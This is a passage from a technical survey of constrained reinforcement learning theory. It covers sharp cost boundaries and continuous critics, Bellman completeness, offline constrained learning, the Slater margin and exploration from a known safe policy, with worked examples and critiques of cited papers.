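Costs in safety problems often switch on abruptly. For example, let z be a robot's position along a corridor in metres, and suppose each step costs 1 in the hazard zone, where z ≥ 0, and 0 outside it. Any continuous estimate f of this cost is wrong by at least 1/2 somewhere. If f(0) is at most 1/2, then f is wrong by at least 1/2 at z = 0, where the cost is 1. If f(0) is more than 1/2, then by continuity f is also more than 1/2 at some point just outside the zone, where the cost is 0.

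This applies to ReLU networks of any size that take the position as input. Each ReLU unit outputs max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network is a continuous function.

The average error can still be tiny. Two ReLU units are enough to build a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width w centred on the edge:

f(z) = [max(0, z + w/2) − max(0, z − w/2)] / w.

This function is exact outside the ramp, and its average error within the ramp is 1/4. If the corridor is 10 metres long and the ramp is 1 centimetre wide, the average error over the corridor is 0.25 × 0.01/10 = 0.00025. A narrower ramp requires larger weights and reduces the average error further, but the worst error stays at 1/2.

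That average assumes the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in the corridor. A robot that gets more reward for short routes might cut along the edge of the zone. If it spends 20 of its 100 steps just inside the edge, spread evenly over the inner half of the ramp, its true cost is 20 and the estimate is 15. Training may even lead the robot to visit such places more often, because the critic underestimates their cost.

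Whether a network can represent the cost of being in a zone exactly depends on its inputs and on how the designer defines the cost. If one input is a sensor that detects the zone, even a linear model can match the cost exactly. If the robot records its position on a grid, a continuous network can also match it at every grid point, because the network's output can change steeply between neighbouring points. If the cost depends on where the robot ends up after a move with smooth random noise, the expected cost is continuous in the starting position, because the probability of ending up in the zone changes gradually.

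Critics estimate q_c rather than the immediate cost c, so the jump in c matters only if q_c also jumps. If the expected future cost is continuous at the edge of the zone, q_c jumps by 1, and every continuous critic errs by at least 1/2. If the expected future cost also jumps by J on entering the zone, perhaps because the robot tends to get stuck there, q_c jumps by 1 + J and the error is at least (1 + J)/2.

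The exception is when the future cost falls by 1 where the immediate cost rises by 1. Suppose the zone is a strip one metre wide and the robot moves forward exactly one metre per step. Just before the strip, it incurs no cost now and a cost of 1 at the next step. Just inside the strip, it incurs a cost of 1 now and none afterwards. So q_c is 1 on both sides of the near edge and doesn't jump there. At the far edge, however, q_c drops from 1 to 0, and a continuous critic still errs by at least 1/2 there.

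Tian and colleagues define ω as a limit on the error at every state and action. If a hazard has a sharp boundary, a continuous network therefore has an ω of at least 1/2, even if it is almost perfect outside a band a centimetre wide. Worst-case realizability fails here, and a bound that allows for an error of ω has to use this worst-case value. An assumption about the average error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, could well hold. But those weights change whenever the policy does, so a small average error early in training does not guarantee a small one later.

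### Low-rank CMDPs with unknown features

*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the designer supply the features. A *low-rank* CMDP has the same form as a linear one, but the learner does not know the feature map φ and receives only a set Φ of candidate maps.

In each round, their algorithm looks for a candidate φ̂ such that, for every function v in a class of test functions, the expected value of v at the next state is nearly linear in φ̂. One search finds the test function that the current candidate predicts worst. Another then picks a candidate that does well on all the test functions found so far. Some test functions are hard to predict only because the next state is random, so the algorithm uses a second batch of data to estimate the error due to this randomness and subtracts it. It then runs essentially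 Ghosh and colleagues' method with φ̂ in place of φ.

The resulting accuracy is an average over the learner's data. After k rounds the mean squared error is of order d²/√k, so a typical error is of order d/k^(1/4). Errors that shrink as k^(−1/4) add up to about K^(3/4) over K rounds, which explains the rate in the theorem. With probability at least 1 − p, regret and cumulative violation are both at most

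(C/ζ)·H³·d²·K^(3/4)·|A|^(3/2)·log^(1/4)(dK|Φ|/p),

where C is a constant and |A| is the number of actions. Liu and colleagues do not know whether √K, the rate for known features, is possible here.

This average accuracy still depends on exact realizability. The true φ must belong to Φ, and the theorem does not cover a class that contains only an approximation of it. Reward and cost must both be linear in the true φ, which excludes costs unrelated to how the robot moves. For example, a painted line that the robot must not cross has no effect on its movement, so features that predict movement perfectly may carry no information about the line. One could add the cost to φ as an extra feature, but then Φ would have to contain the enlarged map, including the jump in cost at the line.

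The algorithm also takes the Slater margin ζ as an input. It appears to need a known cost function as well, because some of its test functions take a maximum over all actions of an expression that includes the reward and the constrained utility. To evaluate them, the learner must know the reward and utility of actions it has not tried.

One step of the proof looks incomplete. To compare the optimal policy with the data, the proof divides by the probability that the previous softmax policy gave each action, which it bounds from below by exp(−2αH)/|A|. This bound shrinks exponentially in K because the softmax parameter α grows in proportion to K. The proof then uses a factor of only |A| without showing why that is enough. The K^(3/4) rate is best treated as provisional until someone fills this gap.

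The violation count leaves out most of the agent's runs. To gather data for the features, the agent makes two extra runs per round for each of the H steps, following the previous policy up to that step and then taking a random action. Each round therefore has 2H + 1 runs, and only one counts towards regret and violation. With H = 6, a robot could collide in 12 of 13 runs without increasing its recorded violation.

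Liu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their bounds are the first sublinear guarantees on regret and constraint violation for CMDPs with unknown features. Huang and colleagues had already studied safe exploration in low-rank problems, with a guarantee that covers every exploration episode. However, they assumed a known cost function and a safe starting policy, and bounded the number of samples needed, not regret.

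### Experiments with learned features

Liu and colleagues tested their method, MFRLC, on their own benchmark, Constrained Latent ComboLock. The agent must move along a chain of hidden states and sees only noisy images. It can go forward, stay, or take a hazardous action. The hazardous action incurs a cost of 1 and either sends the agent back one state or, with probability 0.15, ends in failure. Reaching the end of the chain earns a reward of 1, and the budget limits the expected cost to 1 per episode.

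They compared MFRLC with two standard methods for training neural policies under constraints, Lagrangian policy gradient and constrained policy optimization (CPO). They also included two feature-learning methods, BRIEE and HOMER, to which they added a multiplier. In the main experiment, with six steps and three actions, only MFRLC approached a reward of 1 within the budget. HOMER met the budget sooner but levelled off at about 0.8, while BRIEE reached about 0.4 and exceeded the budget. With eight steps, the averages and standard errors over five runs were as follows.

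| Method | Best reward | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| MFRLC | 0.692 ± 0.136 | 207.4 ± 13.0 |
| BRIEE | 0.505 ± 0.005 | 683.4 ± 2.7 |
| Lagrangian policy gradient | 0.017 ± 0.004 | 747.4 ± 191.5 |
| CPO | 0.012 ± 0.005 | 102.2 ± 75.8 |
| HOMER | 0.004 ± 0.004 | 936.5 ± 31.0 |

"Best reward" is the highest level each run reached at any point, so it overstates performance over training as a whole. MFRLC's cumulative regret was 15,382 over 15,552 episodes. Since the best possible reward is 1, its average reward was only about 0.011 per episode. Its average cost was about 1.013, slightly over budget, although the optimal policy has zero cost. With six steps and five actions, MFRLC's best reward was 0.567, against 0.105 for BRIEE, and its violation was 712. With twelve steps, its best reward was only 0.021.

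These runs are far too short to test the theorem. The six-step task has 64 features and three actions, and ζ = 1 because an agent that never moves incurs no cost. Even with all constants and logarithms set to 1, the violation bound falls below the trivial limit of HK only after about 3 × 10²³ episodes. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their results confirm the K^(3/4) rate.

The benchmark is also an easy test of the constraint. Moving forward has no cost, so the policy with the highest reward has none either, and the agent never has to give up reward to satisfy the constraint. The cost comes from choosing the hazardous action, and the network receives the action as an input, so it does not have to learn a sharp boundary in the images.

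The experiments use a different algorithm from the one the theorem describes. The nested search over features and test functions is intractable for deep networks, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with a contrastive objective, which trains the network to predict the next observation's features from the current observation and action. They state that the theorem does not cover this substitute. The original search includes the reward and the utility in its test functions, but the substitute learns only from observations and actions. In a task where the cost depends on a small detail of the scene, the network's features could omit that detail with little effect on the training objective.

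## Bellman completeness

Bellman completeness is the assumption that the function class can represent the Bellman backup of every function in the class. Realizability concerns only the true value functions, but a critic that learns through Bellman backups also has to fit functions that are not true values, because it builds its training targets from its own current estimates.

### The definition

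Fix a policy π and consider its cost critic. Let F_h be the class of functions available at step h. The backup of a function f from step h + 1 is

(T f)(x, a) = c_h(x, a) + E[f(x′, a′)],

where x′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π takes there. The classes are Bellman complete if, for every step h and every f in F_{h+1}, the backup T f is in F_h. The inherent Bellman error measures how badly this can fail:

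sup over f in F_{h+1} of [ inf over g in F_h of ‖g − T f‖ ].

The inner part is the distance from the backup of f to the nearest function that the critic can represent at step h. The outer part is the largest such distance over all f. Some papers measure distance by the largest error over all states and actions, others by the root-mean-square error over the data. When the learner seeks an optimal policy, the backup uses the best next action instead of a′.

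Completeness implies realizability. No cost remains after the last step, so the critic there is zero. Its backup is the true cost at step H, the backup of that is the true critic at step H − 1, and so on back to the start. With the best-action backup, this argument shows realizability only for the optimal values. *A Tutorial* (2025) points out that for linear classes, completeness does not imply realizability for every policy, nor the reverse.

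### Full returns and bootstrapped targets

A critic can be trained on full returns. The learner takes action a in state x, follows π to the end of the episode and adds up the collisions. The average of this total is the true cost value of (x, a), so the target of a least-squares fit is the function in the class closest to the true critic. If the class contains the true critic, more data brings the fit closer to it. Tian and colleagues' algorithm trains its critic this way, so it needs no completeness assumption.

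A bootstrapped target is the cost of one step plus the current critic's estimate at the next state, c + f(x′, a′). Its average is (T f)(x, a), which generally differs from the true value unless f is already correct. If T f is not in the class, some error remains however much data the learner collects, and the next backup passes it on. Because f is itself fitted to random data, we cannot know in advance which member of the class it will be, so theorems usually assume that T f is in the class for every f in the class.

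The drawback of full returns is that they require runs of π itself. If the data came from another policy, the learner has to reweight each recorded episode by how much more likely π was to produce it than that policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions. If the recorded actions were chosen by coin toss and π always takes the first action, only one H-step episode in 2^H matches π. With 20 steps, that is about one in a million. Bootstrapping avoids the problem because it uses each recorded step separately.

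How much a deep method relies on Bellman completeness depends on the targets used to train its critics. PPO collects new episodes with the current policy, so PPO-Lagrangian can train its critics on full returns or on a blend of returns and value estimates. Methods that reuse old data usually bootstrap.

Another method is to minimise the squared difference between the critic's prediction f(x, a) and its own target, c + f(x′, a′). This fails when transitions are random. Suppose a door leads with equal probability to an empty room, where the robot has 0 collisions, or a crowded one, where it has 2. The true critic predicts 1 at the door, 0 in the empty room and 2 in the crowded one, so on every run the squared difference is 1 at the door and 0 in the room. If the critic instead predicts 0.5 and 1.5 for the two rooms, the squared difference is 0.25 at the door and 0.25 in the room, for a total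 of 0.5. No critic has a lower total, so this method gives the wrong values even with unlimited data and a class containing every function.

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a known remedy, the *minimax* method, which subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in a second class achieves on the same targets. The subtraction removes exactly the unwanted noise if the second class contains T f, so this method needs completeness too.

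### A realizable critic that diverges

Violating completeness can ruin a critic even when the function class contains the true critic. Suppose a robot is at A or B. From either place it moves to B and stays there, and it never has a collision. Future costs are discounted by γ = 0.99 per step. The critic has one weight w and predicts w at A and 2w at B. Since there are no collisions, the true critic is w = 0, so realizability holds.

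If w starts at 1, the bootstrapped target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 at both A and B. The class cannot match both targets, because its prediction at B is always twice its prediction at A. With equal amounts of data from A and B, least squares gives w = (1.98 + 2 × 1.98)/5 = 1.188. Each further round multiplies w by 1.188. After 50 rounds, the critic predicts a cost of about 5,500 at A, where the true cost is zero. As Chen and Jiang note, researchers have known of such examples since the 1990s.

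### Why a larger class can be worse

Adding functions to a class never harms realizability, but it can break completeness. Suppose state s₁ leads to u and state s₂ leads to v, with only one action available in each state. The first step has no cost. At the second step, the robot has one collision in u and none in v. The true values are therefore (1, 0) for both (s₁, s₂) and (u, v).

Let the class at each step contain only the function (1, 0). The backup copies the value of u to s₁ and the value of v to s₂, so (1, 0) backs up to (1, 0), and the classes are complete. Adding the function (0, 1) to the second class keeps the true values in that class but breaks completeness. The backup of (0, 1) is (0, 1), and the only function in the first class, (1, 0), differs from it by 1 in both states. The worst-case inherent Bellman error therefore rises from 0 to 1.

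A learner with these classes would still get the first step right, because the first class contains only the true function. But the completeness assumption fails, so theorems that rely on it don't apply. Adding (0, 1) to the first class as well would restore completeness.

Enlarging a network therefore does not always reduce the inherent Bellman error, because a larger network can represent more targets but also generates more functions whose backups it must represent. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) states that a sufficiently expressive class can generally make the inherent error arbitrarily small. This is compatible with the example, because a class that can approximate every relevant function has a small inherent error, but the error need not shrink steadily as a network grows towards that size. The amount of data the paper's bounds require also increases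 with the capacity of the class.

Making the network larger also does not remove the worst-case error of 1/2 that continuous networks make at the edge of a hazard zone. Suppose the robot's policy and next position both change continuously with its current position. Then for any continuous critic f, the expected value of f at the next step is also continuous. The immediate cost jumps by 1 at the edge, so T f does too. Continuous networks therefore make this error when approximating the backup of any continuous critic, as well as when approximating the true values.

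Chen and Jiang describe completeness exactly for classes in which the designer sorts states into groups and the critic assigns one value per group and action. Such a class is complete if and only if, for every action, all states in a group have the same immediate reward and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Realizability only requires states in a group to have the same true values. For example, two junctions might lead to different halls that each average one collision. Grouping the junctions together preserves their true values. But if the halls are in separate groups, the critic can assign them 0 and 2, and the backup then differs between the two junctions.

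### What the Lagrangian adds

A primal-dual method can train one critic on the combined signal or separate critics for reward and cost. The choice affects what the function class must contain.

Suppose the objective is to minimise delay, so the combined cost is delay plus λ times collisions. The state is a number x, and the function class consists of single ReLU units, v·relu(wx + b). If the delay is relu(x) and the number of collisions is relu(−x), one unit can represent each exactly. The combined cost relu(x) + λ·relu(−x) is V-shaped, and no unit can represent it because a unit never both falls and rises. For λ = 1 and x between −1 and 1, the unit with the smallest worst-case error is the constant 1/2, which is off by 1/2 at x = −1, 0 and 1. At the last step, the Bellman backup of the zero function is this combined cost, so completeness fails there for the combined critic.

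Linear classes avoid this problem because a reward critic with weights w_r and a cost critic with weights w_c combine into a critic with weights w_r − λw_c, which is in the same class. With neural networks, a larger network can represent the combination, since the sum of two networks with k hidden units each fits into one with 2k.

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm and typical Lagrangian deep methods avoid the problem by fitting separate critics and adding their outputs afterward. But if each critic learns from bootstrapped targets, its function class must still be complete for the reward or cost it estimates. The Bellman backup also depends on the policy, which changes whenever λ does, so the cost critic's class must be complete for every policy that arises during training.

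Le and colleagues find a policy by fitting a single critic to the combined cost, then estimate the policy's objective and constraint costs separately. Their function class must therefore be closed under the combined backup at every λ the algorithm tries, as well as under the separate backups.

### Is completeness necessary?

Most research on whether learners need completeness, or only the proofs do, is about *offline* learning. An offline learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot run any policy, so it cannot observe the full returns of a new policy.

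Chen and Jiang proved that completeness is enough if the data have good coverage. Their coverage constant C bounds how much more often any policy can visit a state-action pair than that pair occurs in the data. The number of samples needed is proportional to C·log|F|/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), where |F| is the number of functions in the class and ε is the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest possible return. They conjectured that coverage and realizability alone are not enough, but could not prove it.

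One obstacle to proving the conjecture was that a learner with a suitable set of candidate transition models can build its own complete classes. It uses the optimal value function of each candidate model as a possible critic, and the backups of these functions under every candidate model as the second class. If the true model is among the candidates, both realizability and completeness hold, so a proof would have to rule out this strategy. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) then showed that realizability is enough under a stronger form of coverage, which made the conjecture look less certain.

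Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They constructed a family of problems with S states, two actions, a coverage constant of at most 16, and a class of two functions that contains the true values of every policy. Any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples still does badly on some problem in the family. For a problem with as many states as the robot's 10⁴⁴, that is roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ samples, ignoring constants.

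The difficulty comes from data on states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations, and the learner cannot tell which ones to ignore. Foster and colleagues also proved that when the data come from actual policies, the required number of samples grows either polynomially with S or exponentially with the coverage constant or the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

Some other assumption could replace completeness, so this result does not show that completeness is necessary. It also does not apply to learners that can run new policies. With a simulator that can start from the data distribution, realizability for every policy and good coverage are enough. However, Foster and colleagues say that their construction extends to estimating the value of a given policy. Logged data may therefore not be enough even to check whether a fixed policy meets its budget, although the class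 contains the true cost critic.

### Offline constrained learning with and without completeness

Le and colleagues assume completeness. Their algorithm returns a mixture of the policies it finds, and their theorem bounds both its objective and its constraint costs. One term in the violation bound, 2(V + ω)/B, looks like a slip. Here B is the upper limit on λ, and ω is the tolerance at which the algorithm stops. Le and colleagues say that a large B makes the violation small, but they define V as C̄ + B·Ḡ, where C̄ and Ḡ are the largest values of the objective and the constraint cost in one step, so the term never falls below 2Ḡ. The standard argument would use only the range of the objective in place of V, and the term would then shrink as B grows.

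Le and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated racing car with only images as input, using about 94,000 recorded steps and convolutional networks as critics. The constraints limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane. The mixture policy violated the braking limit in early rounds but later satisfied both constraints. This result does not show that the networks were complete. Le and colleagues write that one cannot in general estimate the inherent Bellman error, and they set it to zero to simplify the analysis.

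Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace completeness with a different assumption. The learner has a second class W that contains the *density ratio* of an optimal policy, which is the frequency with which that policy visits each state-action pair divided by the pair's frequency in the data. For each candidate critic f, the algorithm computes the average of

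w(x, a)·[f(x, a) − c(x, a) − γf(x′, a′)]

over the data and looks for the weighting w in W that makes its absolute value largest. The algorithm does not square the differences, so the noise from random transitions averages out and no class has to contain T f. Weighting by a policy's density ratio turns the average over the data into an average over the states that policy would visit.

This works for comparing policies with the optimal one, but updating λ requires the cost of the current policy, whose density ratio need not be in W. Hong and colleagues therefore assume an oracle that estimates this cost accurately from the data, given realizability and coverage. They cite a method by Zanette as an example, but its error grows with the violation of completeness. If Foster and colleagues are right that their lower bound extends to policy evaluation, no algorithm can meet the oracle's requirements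 on every problem. Hong and colleagues' algorithm therefore doesn't need completeness to improve the policy, but it needs something similar to check whether the policy stays within the budget.

Hong and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, and they report that Le and colleagues' bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)¹⁰. For γ = 0.99, these factors are 10⁸ and 10²⁰. If W does not contain the optimal policy's density ratio, Hong and colleagues' algorithm can still perform nearly as well as any policy whose ratio is in W, but the number of samples then grows as 1/ε⁴.

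Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, assume only that the data cover an optimal policy. They found that restricting the critics to a function class can give the Lagrangian problem false solutions, even if the class contains a true one. They use a stronger realizability condition to exclude these.

| Method | What the function classes must satisfy | What the data must cover | Samples for accuracy ε |
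|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Completeness for combined and separate costs | Every sequence of policies | 1/ε² |
| Hong and colleagues | True values of every policy, density ratio of an optimal policy, and an accurate cost oracle | Every candidate policy | 1/ε² |
| Ko and colleagues | A strengthened form of realizability | An optimal policy | 1/ε² |

### Completeness near the true critic

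When completeness fails, Le and colleagues' bound on the error in a policy's estimated cost includes a term that more data does not reduce. With γ = 0.99 and ideal coverage, an inherent Bellman error of 0.001 can add about 2 to the error in total cost.

Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, argues that this is too pessimistic when the class contains the true critic. The ordinary inherent error takes the worst function in the whole class, including ones that the learner would quickly reject. Zanette considers only functions whose own Bellman error, ‖f − T f‖, is at most r, and defines

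I(r) = the largest distance from the class of the backup of any such function.

Applying the Bellman backup to the true critic returns the true critic, so I(0) = 0 under realizability. As the learner's estimate improves, r shrinks, and so does the relevant incompleteness. In Zanette's bounds for policy evaluation, incompleteness therefore multiplies the amount of data required but doesn't add an error that more data can't remove.

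In the example with places A and B, the part of the backup (1.98w, 1.98w) that the class cannot represent is about 90% as large as the Bellman error, so I(r) is about 0.9r. The minimax method compares the squares of these two quantities, which differ by about 18% of the squared Bellman error. This difference is zero only at w = 0, so the method finds the true critic, while repeated fitting diverges on the same problem. But the difference is much smaller than it would be under completeness, and noisy data would make it harder to detect.

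If γ is 5/6 instead, the two quantities are equal. Repeated fitting then leaves every w unchanged, and the minimax method cannot distinguish the true critic from the others even with unlimited data. Zanette's result is compatible with the lower bound by Foster and colleagues because the multiplier on the data can be extremely large. Zanette's bounds also apply to ordinary bootstrapped critics, but only if the critics converge.

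### Neural networks

Some theorems for neural networks assume completeness. *Going Beyond Linear RL* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies critics with one hidden layer of k ReLU units on d known features. If the class of critics is Bellman complete, or contains the true values of every policy, the paper's algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of samples polynomial in d and k and proportional to 1/ε². The algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any state and action, and the features must cover a ball around zero so that it can test almost any combination of them. If transitions are deterministic, the class only needs to contain the optimal values, but the number of samples grows exponentially with k.

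A class of fixed-width networks need not be Bellman complete. Suppose each action leads to one of two equally likely next states, whose features are different linear functions of the current ones. If the value function is a network with k units, the expected next value is the average of two such networks, which may need 2k units to represent. A second backup may need 4k. The backups may still be close to simpler functions in a particular problem, depending on its transitions and costs.

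Engineers can measure a trained critic's Bellman error on data, but a small error does not show that the critic is accurate. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*. If Δ is the critic's error at a state-action pair and Δ′ is its error at the next, the Bellman error is Δ − γE[Δ′], so errors with the same sign largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, a cost critic that is 10 too low everywhere has an absolute Bellman error of only 0.1. A Lagrangian method using that critic could lower λ while the policy exceeded its budget by almost 10. At the same γ, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can accompany an average absolute value error of anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

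Missing data make the problem worse. If the data contain a transition from one state to another but no transition out of the second, the critic can have a wrong value for the second state and a value for the first that is consistent with it. Its Bellman error on the data is then zero, but its value error can be arbitrarily large.

Fujimoto and colleagues found the same effects in standard benchmarks with deep networks. They used three methods to train critics on a million steps from the policy being evaluated. Direct minimisation of the Bellman error gave the lowest Bellman error, repeated fitting to bootstrapped targets the next lowest, and fitting to full returns the highest, but the ranking by value error was different. When the data came from another policy, direct minimisation could bring the Bellman error close to zero and still leave large value errors, even for state-action pairs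 in the dataset.

These experiments study reward critics and do not measure completeness. A low Bellman error shows that the class contains one function close to its own backup on the data, but completeness requires the class to fit the backup of every function in it. One could test this more directly by freezing a cost critic partway through training, using a simulator to average its targets over many next states, and training a fresh network on those averages. That network's error on new states would show how well it can fit the critic's backup, though a failure of the training procedure could also contribute to the error. Repeating the test throughout training would cover only the critics that the algorithm produces, so it would come closer to testing Zanette's local condition than completeness over the whole class.

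## The Slater margin

Ghosh and colleagues use the Slater margin ζ to cap the multiplier λ. Other algorithms use it in other ways, and papers often run together three assumptions about it:

- *Existence*: some policy has an expected cost of at most b − ζ, where ζ > 0.
- *Known margin*: the algorithm receives ζ, or a positive lower bound on it, as an input.
- *Known safe policy*: the algorithm receives a policy with a positive margin and can run it from the first episode.

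In the robot's building, the existence assumption means that some route averages fewer than 2 collisions a day. A robot that is given the margin knows it is 1 but not which route to take, while a robot that is given a safe policy knows to take the back corridor. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) prove different guarantees depending on whether a safe policy is known or only assumed to exist. They argue that real applications usually supply a safe policy, because a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint is commonly available. Their argument applies better to a robot that can stay on its charger than to a car in motorway traffic.

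### How the margin bounds the multiplier

At the optimal multiplier λ⋆, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than the constrained optimum R(π⋆). This includes any policy π̄ that stays under the budget by ζ, so

R(π̄) + λ⋆ζ ≤ R(π⋆),

and therefore

λ⋆ ≤ (R(π⋆) − R(π̄))/ζ ≤ H/ζ.

Liu and colleagues state both bounds and, like Ghosh and colleagues, cap λ at 2H/ζ. For the robot, the optimum earns 8, the corridor earns 6 and ζ = 1, so the first bound gives λ⋆ ≤ 2, and λ⋆ is exactly 2. The second bound doesn't depend on the rewards and is much looser. With 100 steps a day, it gives λ⋆ ≤ 100, and the cap is 200.

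A suitable multiplier can exist even if no policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Suppose one action has reward 0 and a cost equal to the budget, and another has reward 1 and a cost that exceeds the budget by v. Any λ of at least 1/v makes the first action at least as good as the second. But v can be arbitrarily small, so no cap on λ chosen without knowing v is guaranteed to be large enough. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) makes the same distinction for long-run averages. Its strong duality theorem does not need Slater's condition, and its online algorithm uses the condition only to bound λ⋆.

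### A cap that is too low

Consider a one-step problem with a cost budget of 0.5 and two actions. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0.5 − ζ, and the risky action has reward 1 and cost 0.5 + ζ. The best policy chooses each action half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of exactly 0.5.

The Lagrangian is λζ for the safe action and 1 − λζ for the risky action. The two are equal at λ⋆ = 1/(2ζ). The first bound above is (0.5 − 0)/ζ, which equals λ⋆, so no better bound of this form is possible.

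With ζ = 0.01, λ⋆ is 50. Suppose an engineer gives the algorithm a value of 0.1 for ζ instead. Since H = 1, the algorithm caps λ at 2/0.1 = 20. At λ = 20 the risky action scores 0.8 and the safe action 0.2, and at lower values of λ the difference is larger. The learner therefore plays the risky action and overspends by 0.01 in every episode.

The first three steps of the standard proof still work here. Each episode has a regret of −0.5 and a violation of 0.01, so Regret + 20·Violation falls by 0.3 per episode and stays below any positive bound. Only the last step fails, because a weight of 20 on violation is too small to offset the reward that the learner gains by violating the constraint.

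In this example, the cap stays above λ⋆ unless the estimate of ζ is at least four times the true value. In problems where the risky action exceeds the budget by much less than ζ, λ⋆ is close to 1/ζ, and an estimate of twice the true value is enough to lower the cap to about that level.

Underestimating ζ is safer than overestimating it. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that the margin is hard to estimate in practice but that any positive lower bound suffices, with a corresponding change in the number of samples. In Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, a low estimate makes the regret bound larger.

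A cap that is too low still limits the damage if the learner maximises the Lagrangian exactly. At a cap of ξ, the learner's policy π scores at least as high as π⋆, so

C(π) − b ≤ (R(π) − R(π⋆))/ξ ≤ H/ξ.

With a cap of 20 and a total reward of at most 1, the overspend is at most 0.05 per episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps with a reward of up to 1 per step, the same cap allows an overspend of up to 50. A cap tuned on one task may therefore be far too low on a task with larger rewards.

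### The price of strict safety

The margin also affects how much data a learner needs to find a good policy. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the learner must return a policy whose reward is within ε of the optimum and whose cost exceeds the budget by at most ε. Under *strict feasibility*, the reward requirement is the same but the cost may not exceed the budget.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári compared relaxed and strict feasibility in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, for problems with S states, A actions and a discount factor γ. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Up to logarithmic factors, relaxed feasibility needs about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, the same as an unconstrained problem. Strict feasibility needs about SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²), and they proved that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems.

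The ratio between these is 1/((1−γ)ζ)². Since the largest possible return is 1/(1−γ), this is the square of the bound on λ⋆. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of ζ = 1, strict feasibility takes 10,000 times as many samples.

The two-action example suggests why the square appears. A learner that can only estimate the costs must aim below the budget to be sure of meeting it. Aiming Δ below the budget reduces the reward by λ⋆Δ, or 50Δ when ζ = 0.01. To lose at most 0.1 in reward, the learner can aim at most 0.002 below the budget, so its cost estimates must be accurate to within 0.002. Under relaxed feasibility, an accuracy of 0.1 would be enough. Making an estimate 50 times as accurate takes 50² = 2,500 times as many samples.

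The 1/ζ² dependence on the Slater margin ζ remains under function approximation. Liu (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, studied linear CMDPs with d features and a simulator. The thesis gives upper bounds of order d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for relaxed feasibility and d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, and proves a lower bound of order d²/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for the strict case. These bounds depend on d instead of the numbers of states and actions.

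The lower bound also applies to a learner without a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that a simulator can generate the episodes an online learner would experience, so an online algorithm that beat the bound could be run inside the simulator to beat it there too. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound with the same 1/ζ² dependence for long-run averages. Both results are for tabular problems, in which the learner can list every state.

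### Learning from a known safe policy

Strict feasibility concerns only the policy the learner returns at the end. A stronger requirement is that every episode during learning meets the budget. A learner that knows nothing about the costs cannot tell which choices are safe for its first episode. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues cite a proof by Bernasconi and others that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can meet the budget in every episode and also have sublinear regret, even when there is only one state.

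A known safe policy solves this problem. For tabular CMDPs, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues mix it with the policy that the learner wants to try. Let β be the cost of the safe policy and w a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost. If w is above the budget, the algorithm runs the safe policy with probability

p = (w − b)/(w − β)

and the new policy otherwise. For example, if the corridor costs 1, the budget is 2 and a new route might cost as much as 5, then p = 3/4. The expected cost is at most 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The robot can therefore explore the new route on one day in four while staying within its expected budget.

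The smaller the safe policy's margin, the less the learner can explore. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) reduces this limitation with an algorithm that first looks for a safer policy. Suppose the supplied policy has margin ζ₀ and the largest margin any policy can achieve is ζ. The algorithm finds a policy with a margin of at least ζ/2 in about 1/(ζ₀ζ) episodes and, with high probability, stays within the budget during the search. It then uses this policy in place of the original.

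The regret is then of order √K/ζ + 1/(ζ₀ζ), ignoring logarithms and other constants. With ζ₀ = 0.1, ζ = 1 and K = 10,000, this comes to 110, compared with 1,000 for the simpler method. Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound for tabular problems in which an adversary chooses the losses.

Kitamura and colleagues handle linear CMDPs. Their algorithm adds an exploration bonus to both the reward estimate and the cost estimate, whereas Ghosh and colleagues subtract it from the cost. An unfamiliar corner therefore looks both rewarding and dangerous. Each λ gives a softmax policy that weighs estimated reward against λ times estimated cost, and the algorithm chooses a new λ in every episode:

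1. It computes the policy for the largest permitted λ. If even that policy's pessimistic cost exceeds the budget, the algorithm runs the known safe policy.
2. Otherwise it computes the policy for λ = 0, and runs it if its pessimistic cost is within the budget.
3. If neither case applies, the algorithm repeatedly halves the interval of possible λ values. It runs a policy with a small λ whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

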